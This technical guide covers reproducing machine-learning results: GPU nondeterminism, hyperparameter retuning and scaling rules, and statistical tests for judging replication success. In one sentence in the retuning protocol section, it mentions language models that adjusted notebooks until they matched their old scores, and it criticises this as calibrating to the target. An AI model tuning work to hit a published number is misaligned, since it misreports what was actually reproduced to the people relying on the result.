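### Noise or a shift in the average

Changing the GPU while keeping the precision and using correct libraries should change individual scores but not their average. Summers and Dinneen's experiments show that a difference's original size hardly matters once training has amplified it, and rounding errors have no consistent direction that would favor higher or lower scores. A new GPU with a new seed gives about the same spread as a new seed alone. However, Summers and Dinneen used only V100s, and Coakley's team used many processors but didn't vary the seed, so neither study compared average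 scores between GPU models over many seeds.

Zhuang's team found that nondeterminism hardly affected overall accuracy but had a far larger effect on accuracy for some subsets of the test data. Checking a paper's claim about a rare class or a small group of people therefore requires training with more seeds than checking its overall score.

The average score across runs changes when an effect pushes every run in the same direction. Lower precision can do this, especially in models that rely on exact constants. So can a faulty routine, such as the matrix multiplication that returned wrong output in several CUDA releases. A GPU with less memory can also change the score indirectly, because the replicator may have to reduce the batch size.

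Training on both cards with the same software, as in the V100 project, settles most doubtful cases if the precision is also the same. If the averages agree, the hardware is unlikely to be the cause of a mismatch with the paper. If they differ, switching off TF32 and updating cuDNN are easy to try before suspecting the method.

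## Hyperparameters: keeping the old values or tuning again

A replicator with correct code and suitable hardware still has to decide whether to keep the original hyperparameters. The old values can make a method perform worse in a new setup, but a long enough search for new ones can make the method look better than it is.

### Why good values stop being good

| What changed | Settings most affected | How to avoid retuning |
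|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number of GPUs | Learning rate | Simulate the original batch with gradient accumulation |
| Images per GPU | Batch normalization | Process images in groups of the original size |
| Precision | Adam's epsilon, learning rate | Train in the original precision |
| Optimizer formula | Learning rate, epsilon | Write the old formula into the new code |
| Library defaults | Anything the authors left unset | Set every value explicitly |
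| Simulator version | Reward scale, episode length | Install the old version |

The batch size can change by accident when a script moves from DataParallel, PyTorch's older tool for training on several GPUs, to its successor, DistributedDataParallel. DataParallel splits each batch across the GPUs, so a batch size of 256 on eight GPUs puts 32 images on each. With DistributedDataParallel, each GPU normally loads its own batch, so the same 256 in the script means 2,048 images per step.

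Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before each optimizer step, so a single GPU can imitate eight. Eight batches of 32, with each loss divided by eight, replace one batch of 256 split across eight GPUs. This also helps with batch normalization, which computes its averages separately on each GPU. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) point out that changing the number of images in those averages changes the loss that the network minimizes, and they kept the number at 32 throughout. A modern GPU that takes all 256 images at once would therefore minimize a slightly different loss.

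Changing the numerical precision can also silently change a hyperparameter. The smallest positive number in 16-bit floating point is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so Adam's usual epsilon of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero. Standard mixed-precision tools avoid this by keeping the optimizer's numbers in 32 bits, but code that converts the whole model to 16 bits doesn't.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also comes in two versions. Keras multiplies each gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the running total, while PyTorch adds the gradient first and then multiplies the total by the learning rate. The two agree while the learning rate is constant and differ for some steps after each change. Goyal and colleagues found that the difference can make training unstable when the learning rate rises sharply.

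### The linear scaling rule

If the batch size has to change, the usual advice for plain gradient descent is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor. A batch $k$ times larger means $k$ times fewer steps per epoch, so each step has to be $k$ times longer. Compare $k$ small steps with one large step on the same images:

$$w_k = w_0 - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\nabla L_{B_j}(w_j) \qquad\qquad \hat w_1 = w_0 - \hat\eta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\nabla L_{B_j}(w_0)$$

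If the gradients hardly change during the $k$ small steps, the two results agree when $\hat\eta = k\eta$.

Goyal's team at Facebook tested this on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, which they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Their starting point was a batch of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch of 8,192 is 32 times larger, so the rule gives 3.2. Each row is the average of five runs:

| Batch size | Learning rate | How the team chose it | Error |
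|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Original setting | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Unchanged | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Multiplied by $\sqrt{32}$ | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule, full rate from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear rule with warmup | 23.74% |

Warmup means raising the learning rate gradually, here from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. It helps because gradients change quickly early in training, when the assumption behind the rule is least accurate. For the pooling layer, the engineer's increase from 128 to 1,024 images would have required a learning rate eight times higher, also with warmup.

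The rule fails for very large batches. In Goyal's experiments the error stayed about the same from 64 to 8,192 images, then rose, and beyond 65,536 training diverged (the loss grew out of control). The limit depends on the network. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an older image network without batch normalization, lost about one percentage point of accuracy at a batch of about 1,000 and was hard to train above 2,000 because the higher learning rates made it diverge. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) compared many tasks and found no reliable support for any published rule, so it recommends tuning at every new batch size.

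### Adam and newer optimizers

When the batch size is multiplied by $\kappa$, the usual rule for Adam is to multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt\kappa$. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives this rule for the case where random noise dominates the gradient. Suppose the gradient for one weight has mean $\bar g$ and noise of size $\sigma$. Adam divides the gradient by roughly $\sigma$, so after $n$ steps the weight has drifted by about $n\eta\bar g/\sigma$ and scattered randomly by about $\eta\sqrt n$. For the same amount of data, a batch $\kappa$ times larger reduces the number of steps to $n/\kappa$ and the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt\kappa$. The drift and the scatter both stay the same if the learning rate becomes $\sqrt\kappa\,\eta$.

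A batch 16 times larger therefore needs a learning rate four times higher. The full rule also makes Adam average past gradients over fewer steps, which lowers $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to about 0.984.

The assumption about noise fails for large batches, because averaging over more examples removes the noise. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, therefore treats the square-root rule as a local approximation and predicts that the best learning rate will level off as the batch size grows. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds that the best rate starts to fall.

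The newest test suggests that no single rule works for every model. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tried 216 combinations of rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, all with Muon, a recent optimizer for large networks. The best rule for the language model left the learning rate alone and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. The best rule for the classifier scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay alone. On the language model, both rules that the researchers derived from theory did worse at the largest batches than changing nothing.

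Dang's team also compared five optimizers, tuning each one separately at every batch size. SOAP was the best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it was third and Shampoo did better. A replicator who changes the batch size may therefore get the opposite ranking of two optimizers from the original paper, even with perfect tuning. Testing a claim that one optimizer beats another requires the original batch size, using gradient accumulation if necessary.

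### Measuring sensitivity

A method is sensitive to a hyperparameter if its score changes a lot when only that value changes. The useful test that takes the least compute is to train at half and double the chosen value and compare the change in score with the variation between runs. Goyal's team did this for the learning rate. At a batch size of 256, halving the learning rate raised the error by 0.32 points and doubling it raised the error by 0.08. At 8,192, the increases were 0.53 and 0.31, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.1. The same network was thus more sensitive to the learning rate at the larger batch size.

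Changing one value at a time misses interactions between hyperparameters. For example, a higher weight decay may be harmful at the old learning rate but helpful at a lower one.

It also matters whether the best value in one setup is still the best in another. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, measure this with the THC score, short for Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency. They rank the values of a hyperparameter in each setup, giving tied ranks to values whose results overlap. For each value $h$ in the set $H$ of values tried, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank across setups, and then average:

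$$\text{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\max \text{rank}(h) - \min \text{rank}(h)}{|H|-1}$$

Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. The ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by two, the largest possible difference, gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67. Identical rankings give 0. A high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning when the setup changes. The score doesn't measure how much performance changes, so a replicator should also look at the size of the performance differences.

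### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The problem became widely known through reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) examined two algorithms that other papers used as baselines. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a published benchmark gave one of them, TRPO, an average reward of 1,914 after 500 training iterations. With the best settings Islam's team found, it reached 3,576. A new method could have beaten the published baseline by a wide margin and still been worse than a well-tuned TRPO. The largest of three network sizes did best on this task, but two of the papers Islam's team checked had used a smaller one for their baselines.

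*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to four algorithms, with five runs per setting. PPO averaged 2,790 on a hopping robot when its policy network had two layers of 64 neurons, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300. The policy changed about 33 times as much per update with the larger network, so it may just have needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. Results also depended on the code, with TRPO using two layers of 64 neurons and scoring 1,939, 834 and 205 on Half-Cheetah in three published implementations.

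Obando-Ceron's team studied 12 hyperparameters of two related game-playing algorithms on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 training runs. Good values mostly carried over from one algorithm to the other, but mostly not from short training to training about 100 times longer, and least of all from one game to another. Adam's epsilon was among the settings that most needed retuning for longer training, which surprised the team because epsilon is officially meant only to prevent division by zero.

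### Evidence from pathology images

Hyperparameters can also have large effects outside reinforcement learning, though these are easy to misread. In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on about a million pathology images under 23 configurations. They then tested it on three sets of tissue images without further training. Across the first five configurations, accuracy on lung tissue ranged from 34.92%, about chance level for three classes, to 75.79%.

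Two of those five runs differed only in how each GPU computed its share of the loss, but they scored 75.35% and 34.92%. The paper concludes that the second method, called local loss, makes training unstable. That conclusion is doubtful because both runs gathered gradients from all GPUs, in which case the two methods should in theory give the same gradients apart from rounding. The local-loss run also had the highest accuracy of the five on lymph node images, 59.71%.

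The study ran each configuration once, with the seed fixed at 0, so it cannot separate the effect of a setting from chance. Training for 50 epochs instead of 40 lowered lung accuracy by 9 points and raised colon accuracy by almost 8, which looks more like noise than an effect of the extra epochs. The results do show that a single run of this model is little evidence for or against a published score, but they only weakly support the particular values that the paper recommends.

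### Errors in both directions

A replicator who doesn't retune the hyperparameters can mistake a true claim for a false one. For example, someone who trained ResNet-50 with a batch size of 8,192 but kept the old learning rate would get an error of about 42% and might conclude that the published 24% was wrong.

Keeping a baseline's old values can also make a new method look better than it is. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe a case from 2019 in which a new algorithm, SiMPLe, beat the leading Atari algorithm, Rainbow, when both were limited to 100,000 actions per game. But Rainbow's hyperparameters came from a benchmark with hundreds of times more data. When another team tuned them for the shorter benchmark, without changing the algorithm, Rainbow outperformed SiMPLe.

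Unrestricted retuning can inflate a result, because the best score from many runs is partly luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points. If the new method gets 20 trials and the baseline gets two, luck alone favors the new method by about 0.39 points on average. If the settings do differ, the method with more trials is also more likely to find a better one. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck, but not the advantage of the larger search.

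Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often noisy tuning leads to a wrong ranking of algorithms. They ran four algorithms 250 times for every setting on six small control tasks to get a reliable ranking for each task. They then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs to tune and compare the algorithms. With three runs per setting, 7% of the simulated papers had a wrong ranking on the easiest task to rank and 54% on the hardest. With 30 runs, 22% still had a wrong ranking on one task.

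Their alternative is to choose one setting per algorithm for all tasks together:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale, using the share of all runs on that task that did worse.
3. Pick the setting with the best average over the tasks.
4. Train that setting again many times and report only those runs.

With three tuning runs, this procedure found the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulations, partly because each simulated paper used 250 runs in the last step. The procedure ranks algorithms only by how well they do without tuning for each task, so it suits a paper that claims one setting works everywhere. Tuning on only two of the six tasks, a shortcut similar to common practice with Atari, produced rankings that varied widely even with 100 runs per setting.

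### ResNet-50 catches up

The image classifier ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many later papers compared new networks with its old scores without tuning it again. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the network but trained it with newer techniques, including stronger random changes to the images, a different loss and another optimizer. They also searched for good hyperparameters. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% for PyTorch's standard version to 80.4% after 600 epochs, which took 110 hours on four V100s. A 100-epoch version took 15 hours and reached 78.1%.

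Several published gains shrank or disappeared under the new procedures:

| Network | Accuracy in earlier work | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 77.0% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% |

SE-ResNet-50 adds a small module that reweights the network's channels. It originally led ResNet-50 by 0.6 points, but under new training procedures it trailed at 100 and 600 epochs and led by 0.3 points at 300. Across 100 seeds of the 300-epoch procedure, ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so these differences are probably real, but which model is ahead depends on the training procedure. EfficientNet-B0 went from one point ahead of ResNet-50 to more than three points behind.

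Wightman's team acknowledges that the comparison now unfairly favors ResNet-50, because they tuned the procedures for that network and applied them unchanged to the others. EfficientNet-B0 is also about a fifth of the size of ResNet-50 and was promoted mainly for its efficiency.

A fairer comparison tuned two networks of similar size separately, for 300 epochs each. DeiT-S is a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

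| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beats the other when both are trained with its recipe, so giving them identical settings does not make a comparison fair. When each uses its best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, compared with the 3.7 points between its published 79.8% and the other network's standard 76.1%.

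Wightman's team changed much more than hyperparameters, so the 80.4% ImageNet accuracy they reached with ResNet-50 is not a replication of the 2015 result. A replicator who adds newer techniques to both the old method and its baseline tests whether the method still helps with current training, and should report that separately from whether the paper's result holds.

### Equal tuning for text sampling

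A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Basic sampling can pick any token, and its only setting is the temperature. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Min-p, a newer method, discards tokens whose probability is below a fraction $p$ of the most likely token's. Its paper claimed better quality and more diversity, and was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025.

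Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that in one of the original experiments min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. One table reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 instead of 50.14) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07 instead of 50.43).

The team compared the samplers at equal tuning effort by testing nine models, before and after instruction training, on school math problems. They used 31 temperatures, six values for each sampler's own setting and three seeds. This sweep and a follow-up took about 6,000 GPU-hours. For each sampler, they then drew $N$ configurations at random, kept the best score, and averaged the best scores over 150 such draws. Repeating this for every $N$ from 1 to 100 gives a curve of the expected best score for each amount of tuning.

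On those curves, min-p performed about as well as the other samplers. The original authors objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

The evidence against the claimed advantage is strong for math problems, but the sweep did not cover creative writing, where min-p was supposed to help most. To check that claim, Schaeffer's team reanalyzed the original ratings by human readers. Min-p was significantly better in 1 of 12 comparisons after a correction for multiple tests. The team also saw a possible benefit at high temperatures, where all the samplers produced worse text. The ML Reproducibility Challenge gave the critique an Outstanding Paper Award in 2026.

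### A retuning protocol

The order of the steps matters most, because a replicator who tunes first can never say how the authors' values would have done.

1. *Remove avoidable changes.* Restore the original batch size, precision and optimizer formula where the hardware allows it.
2. *Run the old values.* Train the method and the baseline with the planned number of seeds. If the batch size had to change, run the scaled learning rate as well and label it as a separate result.
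3. *Fix the search before starting it.* Write down the hyperparameters, their ranges and the number of trials. The learning rate comes first, in steps of a factor of two or three around the old value.
4. *Give both methods the same number of trials.* If the new method has an extra hyperparameter, it still gets the same total.
5. *Choose on validation data.* The test set stays untouched until the search is over.
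6. *Retrain the winners with new seeds.* Only these runs count as the retuned result.
7. *Publish every trial,* including crashes and diverged runs, so that others can compute the best score to expect from fewer trials.

For the pooling layer, the search could cover five learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4 and two weight decays, or ten settings per method. At 3 GPU-hours a run, the 20 trials for the two methods would take 60 GPU-hours. The engineer would hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation during the search. The seven final runs per method would use all 50,000 images and take another 42 GPU-hours.

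One run per setting is usually enough for image classifiers, because two settings ranked in the wrong order probably perform about equally well. Reinforcement learning needs several runs per setting because some runs fail completely. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the replicator should extend the range for both methods, again giving each the same number of trials.

The published score should play no part in the hyperparameter search. Stopping the search once the scores match calibrates the new run to the published result. The notebooks that language models adjusted until they reached their old scores have the same fault.

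Someone with enough compute for only a few extra runs, rather than a full search, should use them to tune the baseline's learning rate, since an undertuned baseline is the easiest way to get a false gain. Searching with fewer epochs is risky because the settings that learn fastest early on often don't give the best final results.

### Reading the combinations

Suppose the claim is that the new method beats the baseline. The replicator then has one answer with the old values and one after equal retuning:

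| Old values | After retuning | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The claim does not depend on the exact settings |
| Holds | Fails | The published comparison is reproducible, but the gain came from a poorly tuned baseline |
| Fails | Holds | The old values do not suit the new setup, and the method works |
| Fails | Fails | The replication found no support for the claim within this budget |

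A claim that holds only after retuning needs the most care, because the search gave it another chance to succeed. It is convincing if the replicator can name the change that made the old values unsuitable, such as a larger batch, and if the baseline's best settings changed in a similar way. Without such a reason, the replicator should report the failure with the old values alongside the later success as part of the main result.

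If both attempts fail, the baseline's score is the most informative number. A baseline that falls far short of its published score even after tuning suggests a fault in the data, the port or the evaluation, and the comparison provides little evidence about the method until someone finds that fault. If the baseline matches its published score and only the new method falls short, the paper's claim is more doubtful, although ten trials may have missed a narrow range of good settings.

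Retuning both a method and its baseline often shrinks the gap between them without changing which is better. For example, a method that led by 1.2 points with the old values might lead by only 0.4 after both are tuned. It still beats its baseline, but most of the published gain is gone. The replicator should report both gaps with their uncertainties, because someone deciding whether to use the method needs to know the gap after tuning.

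## Judging whether the replication succeeded

A replicated score rarely matches the published one exactly. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, cites a survey of 513 pairs of original and replicated scores from language processing, of which only 14% were identical. The replicator therefore needs a rule for how close the scores must be. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, collected 50 ways of comparing a study with its replication, mostly from the social sciences, and found no single best one because each suits a different question.

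### One example under six rules

In this invented example, a paper reports that a new training method improves an image classifier. A replicator trains the classifier with and without the method on new software and hardware. Every score is the mean of five runs.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Baseline | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Gap | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation between runs, both methods | 0.3 | 0.25 |

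The six common rules disagree about it:

| Rule | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Within a fixed percentage | Is the new score within, say, 10% of the old one? | Passes |
| No significant difference | Could chance alone explain the difference between the scores? | Fails |
| Inside the prediction interval | Is this where a faithful repeat would usually land? | Just fails |
| Equivalent within a margin | Is the true difference smaller than the margin? | Passes with a margin of 1 point |
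| Small telescopes | Is the gap too small for the original experiment to have detected? | No, so it passes |
| Same ranking | Does the new method still beat the baseline? | Passes |

Steiner, Sheehan and Wong, in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*, divide rules for judging replications into two types. Conclusion-based rules check whether both studies support the same statement, such as "the new method is better". Distance-based rules compare the two studies' estimates directly.

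The percentage rule is the easiest to apply and the weakest. For a reported score of 76.4, a 10% tolerance is 7.6 points, so the rule accepts anything from 68.8 to 84.0. That range includes the baseline's score, so the rule would count a replication as successful even if the engineer had forgotten to turn on the new method.

### Testing for a difference

The second rule uses an ordinary significance test and counts the replication as a success if the test finds nothing. The usual version for two sets of runs with different spreads is Welch's t-test:

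$$t = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{SD_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{SD_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Here $M$ is the mean, $SD$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. In the example, $SE$ is 0.175 and $t$ is 3.44. The threshold for $t$ depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how well the runs pin down the spread:

$$df = \frac{\left(SD_1^2/n_1 + SD_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(SD_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(SD_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

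This gives 7.7, for which the 5% threshold is 2.32. The difference is significant (p = 0.009), and the replication fails.

Now take a second invented pair, with three runs on each side, a standard deviation of 1.5 and means that differ by 2 points.

| | First pair | Noisy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| "No significant difference" | Fails | Passes |
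| 90% confidence interval for the true difference | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 4.6 |

The noisy replication is more than three times as far from the original, but it passes because three runs this scattered give the test little power. The two means would have to differ by 3.4 points for the test to find a significant difference, and it would detect a true difference of 2 points only about one time in four.

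Counting a replication as successful whenever its results don't differ significantly from the original's rewards bad experiments. Running fewer seeds makes success more likely, because with enough seeds any real shift becomes significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the same mistake in social psychology. One journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the statement on a nonsignificant test.

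### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is the range in which a repeat of the original experiment should fall 95% of the time if only chance separates the two. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, give the formula for a mean:

$$M_1 \pm t_{n_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{SD_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{SD_1^2}{n_2}}$$

The prediction interval uses only the original's standard deviation, so the replicator can compute it before training anything. For five original and five new runs, $t_4$ is 2.776 and the interval is 76.4 ± 0.53, or 75.87 to 76.93. The replication's result of 75.8 is just below this range.

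The paper's confidence interval is often used to judge a replication, but it is too narrow because it accounts for the uncertainty in the original mean and not the noise in the new one. In Spence and Stanley's simulations with equal sample sizes, 95% confidence intervals contained only 83% to 84% of the replication means. If a paper reports "76.4 ± 0.13" and the 0.13 is a standard error, about half of faithful five-run replications will fall outside that range.

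The prediction interval is closely related to the significance test. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a large replication project in the social sciences, explains that a result outside the 95% interval in that project differs from the original at the 5% level. The interval therefore has the same weakness as the test, since a noisy original produces an interval so wide that almost any score falls inside it. Its advantage is that everyone can see how wide it is in advance.

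The formula also assumes that only the seed changed, which is rarely true years later. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* predicted replication results in four collections of studies, and its forecasts improved when the model allowed for inflated original estimates and for real differences between studies. For a deep learning score, allowing for real differences means adding a variance $\tau^2$ under the square root to account for the change of stack. If stacks typically shift a score by 0.2 points, the interval widens to ± 0.77 and 75.8 falls inside it.

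The value of $\tau$ is usually unknown, and two stacks, one old and one new, are far too few to estimate it. Coakley and colleagues note that in analytical chemistry, international bodies recommend reproducing an experiment in at least eight laboratories. A replicator who picks $\tau$ after seeing the scores can make nearly any replication succeed.

### Equivalence within a margin

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the two means differ by at least the margin $\Delta$, and the data have to show otherwise. The standard procedure comes from drug research, where companies use it to show that two formulations of a drug act alike. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to Schuirmann and Westlake. It consists of two tests:

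$$t_L = \frac{M_1 - M_2 + \Delta}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{M_1 - M_2 - \Delta}{SE}$$

The first test checks whether the difference is above $-\Delta$, and the second whether it is below $+\Delta$. Both must succeed, so $t_L$ must exceed the one-sided 5% threshold and $t_U$ must be below its negative. With a margin of 1 point, the example gives $t_L = 9.16$ and $t_U = -2.29$, against a threshold of 1.87, so the replication is equivalent to the original within 1 point (p = 0.026).

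An easier way to get the same answer is to compute the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The level is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level. In the example, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.93, which is inside that range. For the noisy pair, it runs from −0.6 to 4.6, which is not, so three scattered runs are no longer enough to pass.

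A replicator can run the difference test and the equivalence test together. Steiner and his coauthors call the combination the correspondence test, and it has four outcomes:

| Significant difference? | Equivalent within the margin? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Equivalence |
| Yes | No | Difference |
| Yes | Yes | Trivial difference |
| No | No | Indeterminacy |

The example is a trivial difference because the score did drop, but by less than the margin. The noisy pair is indeterminate because its six runs are so scattered.

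A "difference" outcome shows that the scores differ, but not necessarily by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.6 points instead of 1, the same example would be a significant difference without equivalence, but its interval of 0.27 to 0.93 would still include many values below 0.6.

### Ranking and gap

If the paper's main claim is that the new method beats the baseline, the gap of 1.1 matters more than the score of 75.8. The whole confidence interval for the gap should lie above zero. Checking only that the same method wins is too weak a test, because a method with no effect would come out ahead half the time by chance. Here the gap has a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.5, so the ranking holds comfortably.

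Another common rule, which requires a significant gap in the same direction in both studies, has the opposite weakness. Heyard and colleagues point out that a replication can fail it just because it has fewer runs, even if its estimate is identical to the original's.

The size of the gap between the two methods needs its own equivalence test. The published and reproduced gaps differ by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of about −0.3 to 0.5, which lies within a margin of ±0.6 points, half the published gain. Both methods lost about the same amount on the new stack (0.6 and 0.5 points), so whatever lowered the scores hardly affected the comparison.

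A replicated gap close to zero is harder to judge, because either the effect is absent or the replication was too small to find it. Simonsohn's test, from *Small telescopes* (2015), separates the two by checking whether the replication rules out effects large enough for the original study to have detected. If it does, the original result is in doubt, although a smaller effect may still exist.

The test's threshold is the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. This is about 1.5 times the original's standard error for large samples, and about 1.7 times for five runs per method. In the example, the original gap has a standard error of 0.19, so the threshold is 0.33 points. A replication fails if its gap is significantly smaller than the threshold. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn stresses that a nonsignificant result alone is not a failed replication.

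Suppose the replicated gap had been only 0.1. With five runs per method, the upper limit of the 90% interval would be 0.39, above the threshold, so the replicator could not call the original result into question. If the replicator followed Simonsohn's advice to use 2.5 times the original sample, or 13 runs per method, the upper limit would be 0.27, low enough to call the result into question.

Lakens gives an example from psychology. A study with 21 people per group found that exposure to organic food makes moral judgments harsher, and its threshold was 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03, and the test ruled out a difference of 0.38 or more (p = 0.004).

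### The rule in the Kaggle study

The study of 12,106 old Kaggle notebooks used a version of "no significant difference". Jin and colleagues compared the mean of each notebook's new scores with the original score in a one-sample t-test:

$$t = \frac{M - \text{original score}}{SD/\sqrt{n}}$$

A notebook passed if p was at least 0.05, or if its new scores were all identical and within 10% of the original. Three invented notebooks, each with an original accuracy of 0.875 and ten new runs, show what this does:

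| Mean of the new runs | Standard deviation | Verdict in the study | Equivalence within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.874 | 0.001 | Not reproducible (p = 0.01) | Equivalent |
| 0.845 | 0.06 | Reproducible (p = 0.15) | Inconclusive |
| 0.790 in every run | 0 | Reproducible (within 10%) | Different |

The notebook closest to its old score is the only one that fails.

The formula also treats the original score as an exact target, but if the notebook's training is random, that score is a single draw. The correct denominator for comparing a mean with one earlier run is $SD\sqrt{1+1/n}$, which for ten runs is 3.3 times as large as the formula's. With the smaller denominator, the test rejects about half of all notebooks that reproduce perfectly.

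The 10% threshold can also be too loose. Jin's team accepted an XGBoost notebook as successfully reproduced after repairing it so that its class labels started from 0, although its accuracy was 0.938 against an original 0.875, which cut the error rate from 12.5% to 6.2%. The threshold would also allow a notebook's accuracy to fall from 98% to 89%, which means more than five times as many mistakes.

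Jin's team had reasons for being lenient, since they had to score the notebooks on different examples from Kaggle's and needed one automatic rule for dozens of metrics. Their rule makes errors in both directions, and the published counts don't show how far these cancel out in the headline figure of 26%. An equivalence test with a margin chosen for each competition's metric would have avoided the odd verdicts in the table, but it would have required a third category for notebooks for which ten runs were not enough to decide.

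### Papers with one run or no stated spread

Many older papers give a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", but a replicator still has to compare something with it. The usual solution is to borrow the spread from the replication and assume that the original stack had the same one. A single run from the same distribution should then fall within

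$$M_2 \pm t_{n_2-1}\,SD_2\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

95% of the time. This is Spence and Stanley's formula with the roles reversed.

The engineer's first three runs of the pooling layer gave 78.4, 78.7 and 79.3, with a mean of 78.8 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The 95% prediction interval for a single new run is therefore 76.5 to 81.1. The published 79.2 lies inside it, but so would almost any plausible result. With seven runs and a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval shrinks to about one point on either side of the mean, and further runs hardly narrow it.

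Proving equivalence to a single run is even harder. With seven new runs, the 90% interval for the difference extends 0.83 points each way, so showing agreement within 1 point requires a new mean within 0.17 points of 79.2. Fewer than half of faithful replications will achieve this. The engineer's plan required only that the new mean be within 1 point. That is a reasonable check, but the report should describe a pass as "consistent with the published score", not "equivalent".

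If the paper reports the best of several runs, the replicator should compare that result with the best of the same number of new runs, or subtract the expected gain from picking the best run.

The small-telescopes test also works here. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, comparing one run of each method has a 33% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.86 points. If seven new runs per method gave a gap of 0.1, the upper limit on the true gap would be 0.48, which is below 0.86. The original experiment could not have reliably detected an effect that small, so its reported gain of 1.2 was probably luck or a flaw in the comparison.

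### Scores over many tasks

Reinforcement learning papers often summarize scores on 26 or 57 Atari games in one number, after converting each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The mean of the scaled scores depends heavily on a few games with enormous scores, while the median depends only on the games in the middle.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which pools all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For eight runs with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 20, the mean is 3.1 and the interquartile mean is 0.75. If the highest score were 10 instead of 20, the mean would fall to 1.8 and the interquartile mean would not change.

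The paper's confidence interval for this number comes from a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the drawn runs over all tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

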